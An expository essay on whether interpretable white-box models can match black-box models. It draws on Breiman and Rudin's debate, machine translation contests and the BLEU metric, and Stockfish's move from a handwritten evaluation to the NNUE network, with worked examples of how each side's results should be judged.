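# Can interpretable white-box models compete with black-box models, and how should the field judge them?

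## What white-box and black-box mean, and the claim that readable models predict worse

A predictive model is a procedure that turns inputs, such as a patient's test results, into an output, such as the probability that the patient survives. In machine learning, a computer uses past examples to set the model's parameters, which are the numbers inside the procedure. A model is white-box if a suitably trained person can read and follow its computation. Some writers prefer the terms "glass-box", "transparent" or "inherently interpretable". People can observe and test a black-box model's outputs, but nobody can follow its computation in human terms, even if they can see every parameter.

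Many researchers hold that making a model readable reduces its predictive performance, which they call the accuracy-interpretability trade-off. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave the claim its best-known form in *Statistical Modeling*. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary. The same dispute has come up in machine translation, chess, weather forecasting, medicine and, most recently, language model design.

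### Closed boxes, open boxes and random boxes

Engineers were already using "black box" and "white box" loosely when the mathematician Norbert Wiener tried to define them in a footnote to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, first published in 1948. Wiener's black box is a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input, though its user need not know its internal structure. His white box is a network that engineers have built to a definite structural plan.

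The inside of Wiener's black box is hidden, but a modern black box can be unreadable even when its inside is visible. Anyone can download the parameters of many large language models, yet those parameters reveal almost nothing about why a model produced a given sentence. Rudin also counts a proprietary formula as a black box, but there the obstacle is secrecy, and the formula itself may be quite simple. She notes that the documentation of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, suggests that people could read the model if its owner released it.

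Randomness is also separate from readability. A stochastic method uses randomness in training, in producing its output, or in both. Suppose a doctor writes down that 10% of patients have flu, 90% of those with flu have a fever, and 20% of the rest have one. These three numbers define a small probability network. A computer can use it to generate random imaginary patients, different ones on every run, yet each number has a plain meaning, and anyone can check that a patient with a fever has flu with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18), or one third. A trained neural network, by contrast, can return the same output for the same input every time and still be opaque.

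The model's training may still have been random. Breiman once trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, starting each run from different small random weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, and each gave a different picture of the data.

### One prediction, made twice

Rudin prints a complete white-box model that a learning algorithm called CORELS derived from Florida data. It predicts whether police will arrest a person within two years:

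1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old man with two prior offences is too old for the first rule but fits the second, so the model predicts arrest. Those two checks are the entire computation, and the model's oddities are just as visible. If his record stays the same, the prediction changes to "no arrest" on his 24th birthday.

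Now give the same man to a small neural network with made-up weights. A neural network passes its inputs through units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. Code his age as a = (22 − 30)/10 = −0.8, his prior offences as p = 2 and his sex as s = 1. Three units each compute a sum and replace it with zero if it is negative:

- h₁ = −1.3a + 0.4p − 0.6s + 0.2 = 1.44
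- h₂ = 0.9a + 0.7p + 0.5s − 0.3 = 0.88
- h₃ = −0.5a − 0.8p + 1.1s − 0.2 = −0.3, which becomes 0

The output unit combines them into z = 1.1h₁ − 0.9h₂ + 1.4h₃ − 0.5 = 0.29. The standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z into a probability of 0.57, which is above one half, so the prediction is again arrest.

Every step is school arithmetic, but it is hard to say what the 1.44 measures. The network also has a serious fault that is not obvious. Raising the man's prior offences from two to four lowers the probability to 0.48, so a longer record changes the prediction to "no arrest". Both active units put a positive weight on prior offences, and the fault appears only when they are combined: 1.1 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.19 for each further offence. A patient reader can work this out in a network with sixteen parameters, but nobody can in one with billions.

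How easily people can read a model depends on its size as well as its form. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that an unwieldy rule list or a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

### Explaining a model from outside

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black-box model's behaviour, produced by a separate method after training. It is faithful if it describes what the model computes. An explanation can be plausible and fit the outputs without being faithful, a difficulty Wiener described before the field existed. He fed the same random noise into a black box and a set of white boxes, and adjusted the white boxes until their combined output matched the black box's. He observed that the result behaves like the black box "even though its internal structure may be vastly different".

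Rudin illustrates the difference with models that predict reoffending, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a second model built to explain one of these could reproduce many of its predictions with a rule about race. A judge who read that rule as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the original model uses race. Rudin adds that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model and make it unnecessary.

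*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a language model design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts are used in the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. It also accepts hybrids, in which some information bypasses the readable parts through a side channel, and describes these as giving up some fidelity to gain capability.

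### Three levels of transparency

Researchers call a design transparent for largely unrelated reasons, so it helps to ask exactly what they can read in it.

People may be able to read a model's equations or its objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. For a linear model, which just adds up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a single solution. Lipton calls this algorithmic transparency and says that deep learning lacks it. But even a full derivation of the equations would not explain what the model has learned. The equations of the sixteen-parameter network fit on four lines, but they do not show what its first unit stands for.

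A model's learned contents are transparent if a person can say what the trained parameters do. Lipton divides this into understanding the whole model at once and giving each part an intuitive meaning. He warns that a part can look clear and still mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

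At the level of behaviour, people can state in advance how a model's output will respond to some change, regardless of its internal workings. A lender might require that a credit score never rise when a customer misses more payments. This guarantee would have prevented the fault in the network above, but it would not have made the 1.44 any more meaningful. Rudin places models with only this kind of constraint at the opposite end of the spectrum from fully transparent ones.

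### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman came to the question through thirteen years of work as a consultant. One of his projects for the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to forecast ozone in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. It used large linear regressions on more than 450 weather variables, and it failed because it raised too many false alarms. Another project for the agency succeeded in detecting chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra. It used a decision tree, a branching series of yes-no questions, and reached 95% accuracy.

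Breiman recalls that when he returned to university life, nearly every article began by assuming a model of how the data arose. He called this the "data modeling" culture and assigned 98% of statisticians to it. They write the outcome as a function of the inputs, some parameters and random noise, estimate the parameters, and check whether the model fits. Their typical tools include linear and logistic regression, so the models Breiman calls "stochastic" are the readable ones. He placed the other 2% in the "algorithmic modeling" culture, which treats nature's mechanism as unknown, looks for any function that predicts well, and judges it by its error on data held back from training.

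Breiman thought the first culture trusted its models too much as descriptions of the world. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a regression, and many of the resulting models will predict almost equally well while differing on which variables matter. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Researchers now call the collection of near-equal models in a given class the Rashomon set. The effect shows that a model can be easy to read and still not describe the world accurately.

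The trade-off enters under the name of the "Occam dilemma". Accuracy, Breiman wrote, generally requires more complex prediction methods. He graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. Random forests got an F and an A+. A random forest grows many trees, say 100, with a random element in the construction of each, and lets them vote. Anyone can read one of the trees, but the vote of a hundred is another matter. Breiman's evidence was the share of wrong classifications on ten datasets:

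| Dataset | Single tree, % wrong | Random forest, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

The forest is more accurate on all ten datasets, but the margin varies widely. On letters it removes nearly three quarters of the errors, or about 450 mistakes in 5,000 test cases. On diabetes it gains one percentage point. The ninefold improvement on the shuttle data is the difference between nine errors and one in 14,500 cases.

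Breiman grew his single trees with CART, a program he and three colleagues had published in 1984. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that CART splits and prunes by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. On that view, Breiman's B applies to CART, not to decision trees in general. This limited objection seems right, because the table shows only that forests beat CART, a narrower result than the claim people took from it.

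Breiman argued that scientists also learn more about nature from the opaque model. He used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression with all 19 variables had an error of 17.4%, and a random forest had 12.3%. Variables 7 and 11 appeared most important in the regression, but a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. To find out which variables mattered to the forest's predictions, Breiman scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much the error rose, which is a post-hoc explanation. The error rose most for variables 12 and 17, and a forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3%.

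This is a good argument against trusting the coefficients of a model that predicts poorly, but it is weaker evidence for the trade-off. The gap between 17.4% and 12.3% is about eight patients. Breiman also reports that a logistic regression on variable 12 alone had an error rate of 15.7%, lower than that of the regression on all the variables, so part of the readable model's deficit came from a poor choice of variables.

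### The replies

David Cox, in a comment printed with the article, called its portrait of mainstream statistics a caricature, though a thought-provoking one. He accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a black box may be the better choice where future cases closely resemble past ones, as in short-term economic forecasting or real-time flood forecasting. His main objection was that people often want to know what will happen under different conditions, such as how an epidemic will develop or how many cancers a 10% cut in medical X-rays would prevent. Held-back data from the old conditions cannot test such predictions, and Cox thought they become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. In his rejoinder, Breiman conceded the point for cases where data are scarce and a decision cannot wait, but he did not accept that it justified using only data models.

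Twenty years later, Kass (2021) sides with Cox in *The Two Cultures*. Testing on held-back data assumes that the test cases are statistically equivalent to the new cases people care about. Kass considers this assumption reasonable in much of business and technology but very strange in most of science.

Bradley Efron criticised the contests themselves. He argued that new methods always look better than old ones, because it is easy to pick favourable examples by accident or to put less work into tuning "the dull old standard". He added that complicated methods are harder to criticise than simple ones. The remedy for the first problem is a matched comparison, in which both methods get the same data, computing power, size and tuning effort. Breiman answered that he had gone to his first neural-network conference in 1992 as a grim sceptic, and that the test results had converted him. This does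 not really answer Efron's objection, which was about how people obtain such results. Efron (2020) later wrote in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* that both the scientific needs and the computing limits behind classical statistics had changed.

A third commenter, Bruce Hoadley, gave a counterexample from the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, where he had built an additive scorecard with 27 customer characteristics and 162 weights. He found that it slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. He proposed, half in jest, a "Ping-Pong theorem" that either side could beat the other's score after seeing it. Breiman replied that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception and that interpretability was a secondary goal that one could finesse. He described a money manager who traded on the predictions of large neural networks, fitted decision trees to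 their inputs and outputs, and showed clients the trees to keep them happy.

### What to ask of each contest

The 2001 exchange suggests checking, among other things, who judged any later comparison of white-box and black-box models. Breiman compared forests with trees himself, having helped to invent both, and Hoadley's employer sold scorecards. An outside referee, or a test that neither side could see beforehand, would provide stronger evidence.

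A comparison also depends on whether its measure captures what users need. Error on held-back cases suits a post office sorting handwritten addresses but is little help with Cox's X-rays. The size of the performance gap matters more than its direction, and judging it requires a standard. Medical researchers sometimes set a non-inferiority margin, a loss of performance small enough to ignore, before a test. Without one, people can call a gap of one percentage point a tie or a defeat as they prefer. A gap also means little if one kind of model had more data or more careful tuning.

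The last question is whether the model was really transparent. A design may have readable equations but unreadable contents, or readable parts that the computation can bypass. The strongest evidence of transparency is that someone other than the designers read the model and correctly predicted from that reading what it would do.

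## Machine translation: from written rules to statistics to neural networks

Machine translation went from a readable method to an unreadable one in two steps. Until the 1990s, most systems followed dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists had written. Systems based on statistics from translated texts overtook them in the 2000s, and neural networks began to take over in 2016. Public contests were held through much of this period, so there is a good record of who judged the systems and how.

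### How a rule-based system translated a sentence

Systran, the best-known rule-based system, was a commercial product that the US Air Force adopted in 1970 to read Russian documents. The general method is easiest to see on a short sentence, such as the French "Les enfants mangent les pommes rouges":

1. The program looks up each word in a dictionary. *Enfants* is a plural noun, *mangent* is a form of the verb *manger*, and *les* can be an article ("the") or a pronoun ("them").
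2. It analyses the grammar. Both times *les* stands before a noun, so it must be the article. *Les enfants* is the subject and *les pommes rouges* the object.
3. It applies transfer rules, which convert French words and structures into English ones. *Pomme* becomes "apple", *rouge* becomes "red", and the adjective moves in front of the noun.
4. It generates the English word forms, such as "children" for "child" plus plural, and prints "The children eat the red apples."

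An engineer can print the result of every step and see where a mistake began. If the system translates *pommes de terre* (potatoes) as "apples of earth", a linguist can fix the error by adding the expression to the dictionary.

People still build such systems. *Precision over Scale* (Kulik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) describes one that translates Polish into Silesian, a regional language of Poland, using 31,757 word pairs and 2,349 grammar rules. The system turned a Polish sentence meaning "Your father worries too much" into one about the dead. The designers traced the error to *martwi*, which can mean either "worries" or "the dead" in Polish.

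Lipton's point about unwieldy rule lists applies here, however. A linguist can follow one sentence through 2,349 rules but may not foresee how a new rule will affect other sentences. Writing the rules is also slow work, and linguists must redo much of it for each pair of languages.

### Phrase tables and neural networks

In the late 1980s researchers at IBM began estimating translations from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Their successors built phrase-based systems. Such a system finds short word sequences that tend to correspond in translated texts and stores them, with probabilities, in a phrase table. The table might give "red apples" a probability of 0.8 as a translation of *pommes rouges*, and "red potatoes" 0.01. To translate, the program divides the sentence into phrases and searches for the English sentence e with the highest score:

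score(e) = λ₁ log P(phrases) + λ₂ log P(e) + …

P(phrases) is the combined probability of the phrase pairs, P(e) measures how common such word sequences are in a large collection of English, and the weights λ set the importance of each term.

An engineer could still see which phrase pairs had produced a translation and delete a bad pair. But the table contained no grammatical rule about adjectives, only thousands of separate pairs in which the English adjective came first, so correcting the entry for *pommes rouges* did not correct the one for *pommes vertes*.

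Neural networks removed the record too. A neural system converts words into lists of numbers, passes these through layers of units, and produces the translation one word at a time. It has no dictionary entry for "potatoes" that anyone could correct. To correct a translation, developers have to add examples to the training data, retrain the network and check whether other translations got worse. Previously, a firm that wanted one fixed translation for a product name only had to add a line to a dictionary. Researchers still held a contest on this problem in 2026, though some of the control seems to have returned. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the contest's findings under the title "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them".

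### Government tests and the WMT contests

In 1966 ALPAC, a committee that US agencies had set up to review the subject, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and US funding collapsed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, returned to the field in the early 1990s. It funded several projects, including IBM's statistical system, Candide, and had people score their output alongside Systran's. The judges found Candide's English more fluent, but Systran conveyed more of the French meaning.

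By the early 2000s the US standards institute, NIST, was running yearly tests of Arabic-English and Chinese-English systems for a DARPA programme called TIDES. NIST scored them using human judges and BLEU, an automatic score that IBM researchers had devised to make frequent testing cheap. BLEU suited statistical teams particularly well because a computer could adjust the weights λ to raise the score. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) examined six fully automatic systems from the 2005 Arabic test. All six were phrase-based, and most of the teams had tuned their weights to BLEU.

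The other main contest, WMT, began as a workshop in 2006 and still takes place every year. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) reports that 14 teams took part that year and that the organisers scored them by BLEU and by hand. One of WMT's goals was a low barrier to entry. Entrants received training text on the scale of 30 million words and a ready-made statistical system, Moses (Koehn, 2007, *Evaluating Evaluation*), but neither was much help to a team writing grammar rules.

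BLEU also affected which ideas researchers pursued. Callison-Burch and colleagues complained that conference papers routinely claimed better translation based on a higher BLEU score, without showing any translations. They pointed to projects that had tried to add syntax or word meanings to statistical systems without raising BLEU, and suggested that these might deserve a second look.

### How BLEU works

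BLEU compares a system's output with one or more human translations, called references. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share of the output's sequences that also occur in a reference. If these shares are p₁ to p₄, then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. Without it, a system could score well by outputting only the few words most likely to be correct.

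Suppose the reference is "the minister refused to attend the talks in Geneva". Here are two possible outputs:

| Output | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the minister agreed to attend the talks in Geneva | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 0.66 |
| the minister would not go to the talks in Geneva | 7/10 | 4/9 | 2/8 | 1/7 | 0.32 |

The first output reverses the meaning but scores twice as high as the second, which is correct. Real tests pool the counts over many sentences and often use several references, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

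Word order is another weakness. Callison-Burch and colleagues took an 18-word output, counting punctuation, in which ten two-word sequences matched a reference. Keeping those sequences intact leaves 18 − 10 = 8 blocks that can be shuffled without losing a match, so at least 8! = 40,320 orderings score as well as the original. For some sentences in the 2005 test, the number was above 10⁷³.

### The 2006 study

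The 2005 Arabic test showed that this was a practical problem. The entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. In a sentence about an Iranian minister who boycotted a conference, it used "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott". Its version of the sentence matched 24 single words of the reference translations, while the version from the system ranked second on BLEU matched 27. Yet the two judges scored the first version 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy, or how much of the meaning survived, and the other version 3 and 2.

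English speakers helped to make this entry by choosing among machine translations of each Arabic phrase and editing the result, so its success is not evidence for written rules. Across all seven entries that Callison-Burch and colleagues compared, BLEU accounted for little of the variation in adequacy (R² = 0.14) and almost none of the variation in fluency (0.002). Leaving out this entry, so that only the six phrase-based systems remained, raised the figures to 0.87 and 0.742. Six or seven points are very few for such a calculation, but the pattern suggests that BLEU can rank similar systems and fail when one of them works differently.

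They then tested a rule-based system directly, comparing Systran with two phrase-based systems on French-to-English translation. They trained the first phrase-based system on 14 to 15 million words per language from European Parliament proceedings. They trained the second on only 1/64 of that text, or roughly 225,000 words, and chose it because its BLEU score was slightly higher than Systran's. They computed BLEU on 2,000 held-back sentence pairs from the same proceedings. Three judges then rated 300 translations from each system for fluency and adequacy.

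Systran had the lowest BLEU score of the three, but the judges rated it much higher than that score implied. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that human judges can rate a system's translations above those of a rival with a higher BLEU score. They advised against using BLEU to compare phrase-based systems with other kinds of systems.

This is strong evidence against BLEU. Koehn had written phrase-based translation software, so the criticism came partly from someone whose systems benefited from the measure. The two statistical systems also had an advantage because they had learned the stock phrases of the parliament whose proceedings were used for the test. The result is much weaker evidence for written rules, because the study covered only one language pair and beating a system trained on 1/64 of the available data would have been a small achievement.

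### What human judges preferred

Human judges also favored neural translation, which suggests that its lead was not just an artifact of BLEU. When Google introduced its neural system in 2016, it had people compare the system with its phrase-based one on isolated, simple sentences, and reported an average of 60% fewer errors. Google was judging its own product, but WMT's human evaluation that year also favored neural systems. Among systems that used only the contest's own training data, and so were matched at least on data, the University of Edinburgh's neural systems came first or tied for first in seven of the eight translation directions they entered.

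By then, neural networks were mainly replacing phrase tables, so these results are only indirect evidence about written rules. Systran's history is more direct evidence, because the company had strong reasons to defend its dictionaries and grammars but still added statistical methods in 2009 and launched a neural system in 2016.

Large language models now lead in machine translation. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators judged the output of 60 systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, winning in 14 language pairs. The professional human translations used as references reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs.

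Automatic scores were also misleading in a contest among black-box systems. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair on the automatic ranking, but human judges placed it considerably below the best. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores may favour systems that generate many candidate translations and use a quality-scoring program to choose among them. For the next contest, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge nearly every entry.

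LLM Reference's *Best LLM for translation* (2026), a comparison site, gives average ranks from that human evaluation, where lower is better: 4.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) had ranked the same contest's systems with a language model as the judge, and got the opposite order, with GPT-5.5 at 4.6 and Gemini at 10.5. The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, which may have favoured GPT-5.5 because OpenAI made both. It also gave the best average rank, 1.3, to machine translations that people had corrected, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. Kim and colleagues think it may penalise the freer choices of human translators, which would be a fault similar to BLEU's.

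*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) notes that human judges differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency. But they have no obvious reason to prefer a neural network's translations to those of a rule-based system, and none of their recent judgments suggests that rule-based systems would regain their lead in the major languages.

### Where written rules still do well

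Rules have not disappeared. Machine Translate's programme for WMT26 includes one system for Northern Sámi and English that uses Apertium, a free platform for rule-based translation. The Polish-Silesian system also uses Apertium, and Kulik and colleagues compared it with neural systems on three test sets. These are some of their BLEU scores, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| System | SiLTT (literary texts) | BOUQuET (community translations) | FLORES (older public benchmark) |
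|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 10.3 | 36.7 | 14.9 |
| TranslateGemma, after extra training on Silesian | 8.0 | 26.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 20.0 | 11.9 |
| Google Translate | 4.2 | 21.8 | 17.7 |

The rule-based system does better on the first two sets. Google does better on the third, but Kulik and colleagues suspect that its training data included the test sentences, which have been public for years. Google's errors elsewhere are consistent with translating through English. For example, "I'll bring the kids" became "they will bring", probably because English verbs carry little information about who is acting.

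Here the readable method has the higher BLEU score, so the same caution applies to its lead. There are no human ratings to check the scores against, and the designers of the rules also compiled the first test set. Silesian had no standard spelling until 2009, and BLEU counts a variant spelling as an error, so some of the lead may come from consistent spelling. Still, a 15-point lead over Google on a test set that other people made is hard to explain by spelling alone.

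Silesian is close to the ideal case for written rules. It resembles Polish so closely that many sentences need new words and endings but little reordering. Clean Silesian text is also scarce. Kulik and colleagues gathered only 22,783 sentence pairs they trusted, and adding about 78,000 noisier ones lowered TranslateGemma's BOUQuET score from 26.3 to 6.2. A team working on French or Chinese has far more good text to learn from and would need to write rules for much larger differences in grammar.

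## Chess engines: a readable evaluation function replaced by a small neural network

Chess engines, the programs that choose chess moves, are a cleaner test than translation because chess players agree on who won a game, while researchers disagree about how to score a translation. Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, has been one of the strongest in the world for years. Until 2020 it evaluated positions with a hand-written formula. Its developers then added a small neural network, and three years later they deleted the formula. They published the game results behind both decisions.

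### Search and evaluation

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described the basic design that Stockfish still follows. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to roughly 1,000 positions, and no computer can calculate to the end of the game. An engine instead searches some moves ahead and uses an evaluation function to estimate how good each resulting position is.

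In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The engine evaluates the nine resulting positions, with positive numbers favouring White. If Black makes the best reply to each move, White's three moves lead to +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

Modern engines save work with alpha-beta search. Once the engine has calculated that the first move guarantees +1, it can abandon the second move as soon as it finds the reply worth −7, without examining Black's other replies.

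### The handwritten formula

Shannon also gave a sample evaluation function. It counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. It subtracts 0.5 for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, since such pawns are hard to defend, and adds 0.1 for each legal move. Shannon called an exposed king a weakness but gave it no weight, so the penalty of 0.7 used here is an assumption.

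Suppose White is a pawn down and has an exposed king. Black has three weak pawns, and White has 38 legal moves to Black's 30. The evaluation is

−1 (material) − 0.7 (king safety) + 3 × 0.5 (pawn structure) + 8 × 0.1 (mobility) = +0.6

White is slightly better, and a player who disagrees can say which term is wrong.

Stockfish's formula had the same form but was far more detailed. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, prints its middle-game version as a sum of eleven named terms, each with its own calculation. For king safety, the Stockfish code from 2022 first adds up "king danger" points. Leaving out the smaller terms, an attack by a knight and a rook might score as follows:

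- 2 attackers × (76 for the knight + 45 for the rook) = 242
- 3 weakly defended squares near the king × 183 = 549
- 1 safe square from which the knight can give check = 805

The danger points total 1,596. The code squares this and divides by 4,096, which gives a middle-game penalty of 622 internal units. If the attacker has no queen, the code subtracts 873 danger points before squaring, and the penalty falls to 128. A chess player can recognise in this rule the usual advice to exchange queens when under attack.

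The weights themselves are harder to explain. Developers tuned the formula by playing test games. Their standard method, which is stochastic, plays short matches with a weight set slightly higher and slightly lower, then moves the weight towards the value that won more. A reader can see what the 873 does, but the only reason it is 873 rather than 850 is that the engine won more games with that value.

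### AlphaZero, Elo ratings and NNUE

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, a neural-network program that had learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten Stockfish in a match. Stockfish kept its handwritten formula for some time afterward. The Stockfish team reported that Stockfish 11, which still used the formula, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost.

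An Elo rating measures playing strength relative to other players. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 150 points gives an expected score of 0.70, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of 10 to 1.

AlphaZero's successors, such as the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, used large networks that needed graphics processors to run well. The network that changed Stockfish is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu designed it for shogi, or Japanese chess, in 2018, and Hisayori Noda adapted it for Stockfish, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

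NNUE's inputs are simple facts, such as "there is a white knight on g1". Each true fact adds its own list of weights to a running total, and further layers convert the total into a score. When the knight moves to f3, the engine subtracts the weights for g1 and adds those for f3. Updating the total instead of recomputing it makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

Developers trained the first networks to reproduce the scores that engine searches had given to millions of positions. The network learned to estimate in one step the score a search would give. Stockfish probably ran many of those searches, so its handwritten formula probably helped produce the training scores. Unlike the formula, the network has no term for king safety that anyone could inspect or correct.

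### How much the network gained

The developers added NNUE to Stockfish on 6 August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a 60,000-game match in which the version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored (24,193 + 13,632)/60,000 = 0.630, which corresponds to an Elo advantage of 400 × log₁₀(0.630/0.370), or about 93 points. In a second match, with more computing power for both sides, the advantage was 89 points.

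Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was about 130 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 11. That figure includes other improvements made since Stockfish 11, so 90 points is a better estimate of the network's contribution.

This comparison was fairer than most. Both versions had the same time on the clock, although the network roughly halved the number of positions the engine could examine per second. The network won because its evaluations were accurate enough to make up for the much smaller search. The Stockfish developers who judged the comparison had also written the losing formula and spent years tuning it, so Efron's complaint that researchers neglect the old method hardly applies.

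The network, however, learned from millions of scored positions, and the match did not include a readable formula fitted to the same positions. Like Breiman's comparison of random forests with CART, the match shows only that a black-box model beat one readable method. The size of the gap also depends on hardware, because some processors run the network much faster than others.

The formula remained in Stockfish for three more years, mainly to evaluate positions in which one side was far ahead. The developers deleted it in July 2023, and Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was the first official version without it. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their explanation that the formula made up about a quarter of the engine's code and that ideas for using it to improve the network had not succeeded. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the engine's rating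 by between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo points.

By then an engine using only the formula was about 250 points weaker, according to project documentation quoted in Lichess' *SF wiki exploration*. That gives the network an expected score of 0.81. Efron's complaint does apply here, because the developers stopped improving the formula after they adopted the network. The 90-point gap from 2020 is better evidence of how much playing strength an engine loses by using a readable formula.

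### What people can still read

The search is still ordinary code written by people. It can output the best line of play it found for both sides, and a programmer can find out why it stopped examining a move. But no one could follow a whole search by hand, because Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware, according to its team.

A Stockfish evaluation of 1.0 once meant an advantage of about one pawn. According to the Stockfish team, it now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. The new score is a clear measure of the likely result, but it does not show what is good about the position.

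Some human chess concepts have returned as inputs to the network. Stockfish 18 added information about threats, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, added information about pairs of pawns. People choose these inputs, but the network learns during training how much weight to give them.

### Fishtest

Stockfish's developers test nearly every change on Fishtest, a public system that runs on volunteers' computers. Fishtest plays the changed engine against the current one and applies a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses as the games come in and stops when the evidence clearly favours one.

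Suppose Fishtest is testing whether a change wins 50% or 60% of its games, ignoring draws. Each win adds ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 to a running total, and each loss adds ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. Fishtest accepts 60% if the total reaches 2.94 and 50% if it falls to −2.94. These limits keep the chance of accepting the wrong hypothesis at about 5%, because 2.94 is the logarithm of 0.95/0.05. Seventeen wins in a row would be enough to pass, but real improvements to Stockfish are so small that a test usually takes tens of thousands of games.

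The two hypotheses, which developers call bounds, depend on the purpose of the change. A change meant to add strength must first pass a test with bounds of 0 and 2, in which each side has 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. It must then pass a test with bounds of 0.5 and 2.5 and six times as much thinking time. VandeVondele (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251130-2058*, used these bounds for a new network, so developers test the black-box part of the engine in the same way as new code.

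A simplification also has to pass both tests, but with bounds of −1.75 and 0.25. Nurnberg (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629*, shows that these bounds were still in use in August 2026. They are measured in "normalized Elo", which adjusts for how often games end in draws. In the tests of the formula's removal, one ordinary Elo point equalled about two normalized points.

Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* treats such a test as a random walk between two limits. On that approximation, the chance of passing is 1/(1 + 19^(−t)), where t is the change's true effect minus the midpoint of the bounds. If the effect is the same in both tests, the chances of passing both are:

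| True effect (normalized Elo) | As an addition | As a simplification |
|---|---|---|
| −1.75 | below 0.01% | 0.3% |
| −0.75 | below 0.01% | 25% |
| 0 | 0.06% | 81% |
| +1 | 9% | 99% |
| +2 | 77% | above 99% |

A change that doesn't affect playing strength will almost certainly fail as an addition but has about an 80% chance of passing as a simplification. In *Dev Builds » 20250702-1631*, the developer Daniel Monroe (2025) removed part of a search rule and tested the change under the simplification bounds. The simpler engine passed, although it lost slightly more games than it won in both tests, with 76,814 wins and 76,881 losses in the first and 60,801 wins and 60,802 losses in the second.

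The rule for simplifications works like the non-inferiority margin in a medical trial. Developers also limit retries, because a useless change might eventually pass by luck. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* suggests at most four or five attempts per idea.

But on Fishtest, simplicity refers to the code. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* defines a simplification as a change that makes the code and algorithms clearer, usually with fewer lines or processor instructions. Deleting the handwritten evaluation made the program much shorter but also removed the part that a chess player could best understand.

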